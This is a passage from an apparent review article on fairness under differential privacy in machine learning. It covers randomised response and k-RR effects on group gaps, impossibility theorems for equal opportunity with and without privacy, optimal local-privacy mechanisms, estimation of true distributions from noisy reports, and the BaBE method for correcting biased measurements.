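Makhlouf and Arcolezi call their results preliminary because they cover only one sensitive attribute and three measures of fairness. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, who later derived an optimal mechanism, point out that the results are also limited to randomised response and to a sensitive attribute with two values. The limit to two values is serious because the guarantee for people with the same features fails with three groups.

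Take three ethnic groups with margins of 0.05, 0.20 and −0.30 at some income. The baseline lends to the first two groups and rejects the third. Under k-RR with k = 3, each group's new margin is proportional to

(e^ε − 1) · Δₐ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃),

and the sum in the second bracket is −0.05. At ε = 0.5 the results are about −0.02, 0.08 and −0.24, so the model now rejects the first group as well. Noise has created a gap between two groups that the baseline treated alike. Makhlouf's takeaway that privacy "does not bring fake discrimination" thus holds for two groups but not in general.

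Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove that, for any number of groups, k-RR never increases the largest difference between groups in the rate of favourable outcomes recorded in the training data. This result is compatible with the example because it concerns the recorded outcomes, not the model's predictions, and covers only the gap between the two groups that are furthest apart.

The theorems also do not cover people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once, such as black women, whom a comparison by race or sex alone can overlook. They do not cover noise on several attributes either. Randomising a proxy along with the sensitive attribute would mix people who differ in their features as well as their group, and the lemma has no term for that. In experiments by Makhlouf and colleagues, such noise often narrowed gaps further, but no theorem yet establishes when it must.

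## What fairness costs in accuracy, and how the noise can be better designed or corrected

Randomised response often narrows the gap between groups, but for some data no model can close it completely (an equal opportunity difference of exactly zero) and still beat trivial accuracy. Trivial accuracy is the best score possible when everyone gets the same answer. Researchers first argued this limit for private models, and then proved it for models without privacy.

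### Guaranteed fairness under differential privacy

In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) argued that differential privacy can rule out exact fairness even if the learning algorithm knows the whole population. They concluded that no algorithm can beat trivial accuracy if it satisfies ε-differential privacy and always produces a model with equal opportunity.

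Agarwal (2020), in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, reported an error in the proof by Cummings and colleagues. At one step the proof needs a classifier that favours one group among people whose true outcome is favourable. Cummings and colleagues gave the two groups' rates as 1/4 − τ and 1/4 + τ, but by Agarwal's calculation both rates are 1, which makes the classifier fair. Agarwal still believed the conclusion and proved a stronger version differently, which also rules out approximate fairness and covers statistical disparity.

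The new proof starts from an algorithm that has a nonzero chance of producing a particular classifier from one dataset. Under ε-differential privacy, changing one record can divide that chance by at most e^ε, so it never reaches zero. Changing enough records turns any dataset into any other, so the algorithm could produce the same classifier from any dataset. If the algorithm guarantees fairness, that classifier must be fair in every possible population.

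Only a classifier that gives everyone the same answer can pass this test. Any other classifier rejects some kind of person in one group and accepts some kind of person in the other. In a population of only these two kinds, it rejects everyone in the first group who would repay a loan and accepts everyone in the second who would.

The theorem holds for every finite ε, even for values so large that almost no privacy remains. It applies to algorithms that guarantee fairness, and even a one-in-a-billion chance of an unfair model violates that guarantee. Cummings and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that is private and, with high probability, approximately fair. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* avoids the theorem by relaxing privacy instead. Its definition of privacy adds a small allowance δ to the permitted probability, so the chance of producing a given classifier can drop to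 zero from one dataset to the next.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh write that no comparable incompatibility is known for local differential privacy. This holds for the experiments described so far, which randomise only sensitive attributes. But if people randomised their *whole* records, any model trained on the randomised records would also satisfy ordinary differential privacy, and Agarwal's argument would apply.

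### Equal opportunity without any privacy

Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) dropped the privacy requirement from Agarwal's theorem in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*. Palamidessi presented this negative result in her 2021 lecture, and it appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022. It applies only to some data distributions, whereas Agarwal's theorem covers all of them.

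The result depends on the features not fully determining the outcome. If income and group determined who would repay, the most accurate model would make no mistakes. It would accept everyone in both groups who would repay, so equal opportunity would not reduce accuracy. This compatibility was part of the measure's original appeal. But in real data, people with identical features often have different outcomes. Rejecting applicants with a 45% chance of repaying is the most accurate choice, yet 45% of them would have repaid. If these applicants belong mostly to one group, the most accurate model produces a gap between the groups' acceptance rates among people who would repay.

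One of the paper's examples, scaled up to 800 loan applicants, shows how much this can matter:

| | Applicants | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, low income | 300 | 135 | 165 |
| Group 0, high income | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Group 1, low income | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Group 1, high income | 200 | 160 | 40 |

If the bank accepts everyone, it is right about 520 applicants, or 65%. The only applicants more likely to default than to repay are those in group 0 with a low income. If the bank rejects all 300 of them, it is right about 165 of them instead of 135, which raises its overall accuracy to 68.75%, the highest possible. But it then accepts only 75 of the 210 people in group 0 who would repay (36%), compared with all 310 such people in group 1.

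To restore equality without reversing those rejections, the bank would have to turn away 64% of the people in group 1 who would repay. Even if it started with low-income applicants, whose rejection does the least damage, accuracy would fall to about 52%.

A partial version fails too. If the bank rejects just enough low-income applicants in group 0 to lower that group's rate by one percentage point, it gains about 0.5 correct decisions on average. Equal opportunity then requires lowering group 1's rate by one point as well, which loses at least 2.1 correct decisions because everyone in group 1 is likely to repay. Each such step loses more than it gains, so the most accurate policy with equal opportunity is to accept everyone. Choosing applicants by lottery doesn't help, since the calculation already covers rejecting any fraction of a category.

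The loss can be larger than in this example. Pinzón and colleagues randomly generated another dataset to satisfy the conditions of their theorem, with a disadvantaged group that makes up 23% of the population. Requiring equal opportunity lowers the best possible accuracy on this dataset from about 87% to 81%, which is again the trivial level.

### When equal opportunity and accuracy are compatible

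Pinzón and colleagues also give a simple condition that rules this out. Each group must contain some people with a better than even chance of a favourable outcome and some with a worse than even chance. If accepting everyone is more accurate than rejecting everyone, the bank can then reject a few people with worse than even chances in both groups, in proportions that keep the rates equal, and each rejection improves accuracy. If rejecting everyone is more accurate, it can instead accept a few people with better than even chances in both groups.

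The example fails the condition because group 1 has no applicants who would probably default. Adding 20 applicants to group 1, of whom 8 would repay, satisfies the condition. The best accuracy with equal opportunity is then 65.0%, compared with 64.4% for accepting everyone and 68.5% without the fairness requirement. So "compatible" means only that a fair model can be more accurate than the trivial one, perhaps by very little.

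The condition is not necessary either. If only 30 of the 300 low-income applicants in group 0 would repay, rejecting all 300 improves accuracy by more than the bank loses by also rejecting some applicants in group 1 who are likely to repay. The bank reaches about 74% accuracy with equal opportunity, compared with 52% if it accepts everyone. The longer journal version, *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity* (2024), characterises the data for which accuracy and equal opportunity are compatible.

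Pinzón and colleagues leave open whether the incompatible datasets must themselves be unfair in some sense. The answer affects how much the lost accuracy matters. If low-income members of group 0 do repay less often, equality makes the bank's predictions less accurate. If the records understate how often they repay, part of the measured loss is not real, because predictions that disagree with the biased data are counted as errors.

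### Choosing noise that reduces unfairness

Some of the proposed remedies design or correct the noise added for privacy, while others correct bias that was in the data before the noise was added.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh look for the local mechanism whose noise most reduces the gap between groups in the rate of favourable outcomes recorded in the training data. Pure noise would remove that gap entirely but make the attribute useless, so they search only among mechanisms with a privacy level of exactly ε.

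For an attribute with two values the answer is a formula. Members of the larger group report their true value with probability 1/2, and members of the smaller group with probability

1 − e^(−ε) / 2.

At ε = 1 the second probability is about 82%. The formula is optimal as long as nobody is more likely to report the false value than the true one. Without that condition, the larger group could misreport more than half the time and shrink the gap further.

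Take a population of 300 minority and 700 majority members, with a true gap of 0.30 in favourable outcomes. The table compares the optimal mechanism with ordinary randomised response:

| | RR, ε = 1 | Optimal, ε = 1 | RR, ε = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reports, minority | 73% | 82% | 66% |
| True reports, majority | 73% | 50% | 66% |
| True reports, everyone | 73% | 59% | 66% |
| Gap in the noisy data | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

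At the same ε, the optimal mechanism leaves a smaller gap than randomised response. But randomised response at a slightly lower ε leaves an equally small gap, with stronger privacy and more true reports than the optimal mechanism. The mechanism is optimal only if ε may not go below its set value, and an organisation that wants a smaller gap would rarely have a reason to set such a limit.

For an attribute with more values there is no formula. Instead, a numerical search chooses the probabilities that a person with value i reports value j, so as to minimise the largest relative difference between any group's rate of favourable outcomes and the overall rate. The probabilities must satisfy ε-LDP and favour the true value, and the share of false reports must stay below a chosen limit. The search also requires each group's size and rate of favourable outcomes, which is awkward because local privacy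 is meant to keep the true attributes from the collector.

Fairer training data do not automatically produce a fairer model. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove that, if two models are equally accurate, the one trained on data with the smaller gap has a statistical disparity no larger than the other's. This holds for models that approve people at the same overall rate as the data and whose accuracy or disparity cannot be improved, at that rate, without worsening the other. The theorem covers two groups and assumes that their recorded sizes are the same in both datasets. The optimal mechanism never meets that last assumption when compared with the true data or with randomised response at the same ε. In the example above, it raises the recorded minority from 30% to 59%. The evidence that the mechanism leads to fairer models therefore comes from the experiments.

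Ghoukasian and Asoodeh followed the protocol of the 2023 studies. With gender as the sensitive attribute, the new mechanism's accuracy stayed close to that of randomised response and the baseline. As ε grew, both statistical disparity and equal opportunity difference nearly halved on the law-school data, but the improvement on Adult was much smaller. With five or ten groups, the mechanism did about as well as k-RR at small ε and better at large ε.

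The formula predicts an advantage at large ε, where randomised response becomes almost truthful but the optimal mechanism still makes the larger group toss a coin. Comparing the two mechanisms at equal accuracy or an equal gap, instead of equal ε, would show whether the design itself helps.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh did make such a comparison with FairProjection, a method that adjusts a finished model's predictions to meet a fairness target. On Compas, both methods were 68.1% accurate, and the statistical disparity was 24.3 percentage points with their mechanism at ε = 1 and 26.8 with FairProjection. On Adult, both were 86.1% accurate, and the disparities were 11.0 and 11.5 points. The improvement is modest, and most of the gap remains. On German credit, their mechanism was 76.3% accurate, compared with 70.4% for FairBalance, which reweights training records. The two had the same equal opportunity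 difference, but their mechanism did worse on a measure that also counts errors among people with unfavourable outcomes.

### Recovering the true distribution from noisy reports

The group sizes that such a design needs can come from randomised reports. If a share φ of people report a value, p is the probability of a true report and q the probability of each false one, the estimated true share is

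(φ − q) / (p − q).

This estimate can be negative. For example, with three values, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, if 55%, 33% and 12% of people report them, the formula gives 87.5%, 32.5% and −20%. One common correction sets the negative number to zero and rescales the others, giving 73%, 27% and 0%. Another takes the closest valid distribution, which is 77.5%, 22.5% and 0%.

*Estimating the True Distribution of Data Collected with Randomized Response* (Pinzón, ElSalamouny and colleagues, including Palamidessi, 2026) instead computes the distribution that makes the observed reports most likely. Its algorithm sorts the reported shares and sets the smallest estimates to zero until the formula gives no negative numbers. In the example, it assumes that nobody has the third value, so noise alone should make that value 20% of reports. It then scales the other two reported shares down to 50% and 30% and applies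 the formula, which gives exactly 75% and 25%.

An older method, the iterative Bayesian update, approaches the same answer by repeated correction. In one test with 500 possible values, 10,000 people and ε = 1, it needed about 7,000 rounds to get close. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the exact formula had already appeared in the supplement to a 2016 paper by Kairouz, Bonawitz and Ramage. It adds a full proof, a fast algorithm and a comparison with the two repairs. Each repair was more precise than the other for some distributions, and the new estimate's precision was consistently between theirs.

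Pinzón and colleagues measure the error and speed of these estimates, but not their effect on fairness. The method recovers shares of a population and cannot be used to identify which group a person belongs to. An auditor could still apply it to group and outcome together to estimate the true gap between groups when noise has hidden it.

Correcting for the noise during training could also undo its benefits for fairness. According to the 2024 theorems, randomised response narrows a gap when it keeps the model from learning that people with the same features have different outcomes depending on their group. An analyst who knows ε and has enough records can recover that difference, rebuild the baseline model and apply it to people whose true group is known.

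### Estimating what a biased measurement hides

*BaBE* (Bayesian Bias Elimination; Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi, 2023) addresses bias in the data rather than privacy noise. The method is for decisions that should depend on something nobody records. For example, a health system may want to help the sickest patients but have data only on what each one spends on care. Black patients in the United States spend less than equally sick white patients, partly because they have less money and less trust in the medical system, so a rule based on spending overlooks many sick Black patients.

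BaBE estimates the hidden explaining variable E (health) from the observed measurement Z (spending) and the group S. It also needs the bias mechanism P[Z | E, S], which is the probability of each level of spending given a person's health and group. This must come from another source, such as a smaller study with full medical examinations.

The method begins by assuming that every value of E is equally common in a group, and then repeats one step:

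new P(e) = Σ over z of f(z) · P[z | e, s] · P(e) / Σ over e′ of P[z | e′, s] · P(e′).

Here f(z) is the share of the group with measurement z, and P(e) is the current estimate of the share with hidden value e. This is the iterative Bayesian update again, with social bias in place of privacy noise.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 380 have high spending. Earlier studies have found that 50% of the seriously ill in this group have high spending, as do 10% of the others. BaBE starts from a guess that 50% of the group are seriously ill, and calculates from this that 83% of the high spenders and 36% of the low spenders are. Averaged over all 1,000 patients, that gives 54%, which becomes the new guess. The next round gives 57%, and the estimate settles at 70%, the only value that would produce 380 high spenders.

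Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that each patient is seriously ill. Of the 620 low spenders, 350 (56%) are seriously ill, so BaBE marks low spenders in this group for extra care as well. It also marks the 300 patients who are not seriously ill, because spending alone cannot separate them from the rest.

Binkyte and colleagues tested BaBE on synthetic data in which a biased score kept most qualified members of one group below the threshold. Decisions based on that score had an equal opportunity difference close to 1, which BaBE reduced to nearly zero. BaBE also worked when the group's true qualifications differed from those in the data used to learn the bias. A decision tree trained on that data was almost as accurate as BaBE when the populations matched, but its accuracy fell when they differed. The test conditions were favourable, however, because the score contained very little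 random error and the bias was almost a fixed formula.

They also tested BaBE on 8,243 records from a US health survey, where chronological age was the observed measurement and biological age, estimated from biomarkers, was the hidden variable. BaBE again brought the equal opportunity difference between black and white people close to zero, and it was more accurate overall than two methods designed to equalise the groups' rates of favourable decisions.

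Accuracy and fairness can improve together here because Binkyte and colleagues judge a decision by the hidden variable instead of the biased record. The hidden variable fully determines the right decision, so equal opportunity does not reduce accuracy in this case. BaBE gets closer to this result the better the measurement reflects the hidden variable.

The method also depends on the bias mechanism being correct and still holding in the new population. If Black patients' trust in doctors has improved since the original study, BaBE will overcorrect. If two states of health lead to the same pattern of spending, BaBE cannot tell them apart, however much data it has. The best estimate is unique only if the matrix of bias probabilities is invertible, although BaBE still worked well in experiments where the matrix was not invertible.

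BaBE offers no privacy either, and it needs each person's true group to choose the right correction. If people randomised the group they reported, BaBE would apply the wrong group's correction to some of them. Binkyte and colleagues do not test this case.

Arcolezi, who led the first of the 2023 experiments, is now working on AI-PULSE, a project that aims to study the basic trade-offs between privacy, fairness and accuracy and to design methods that enforce all three together. According to Arcolezi's *Projects* page, it runs from 2025 to 2029 with €347,310 from the French National Research Agency (ANR).
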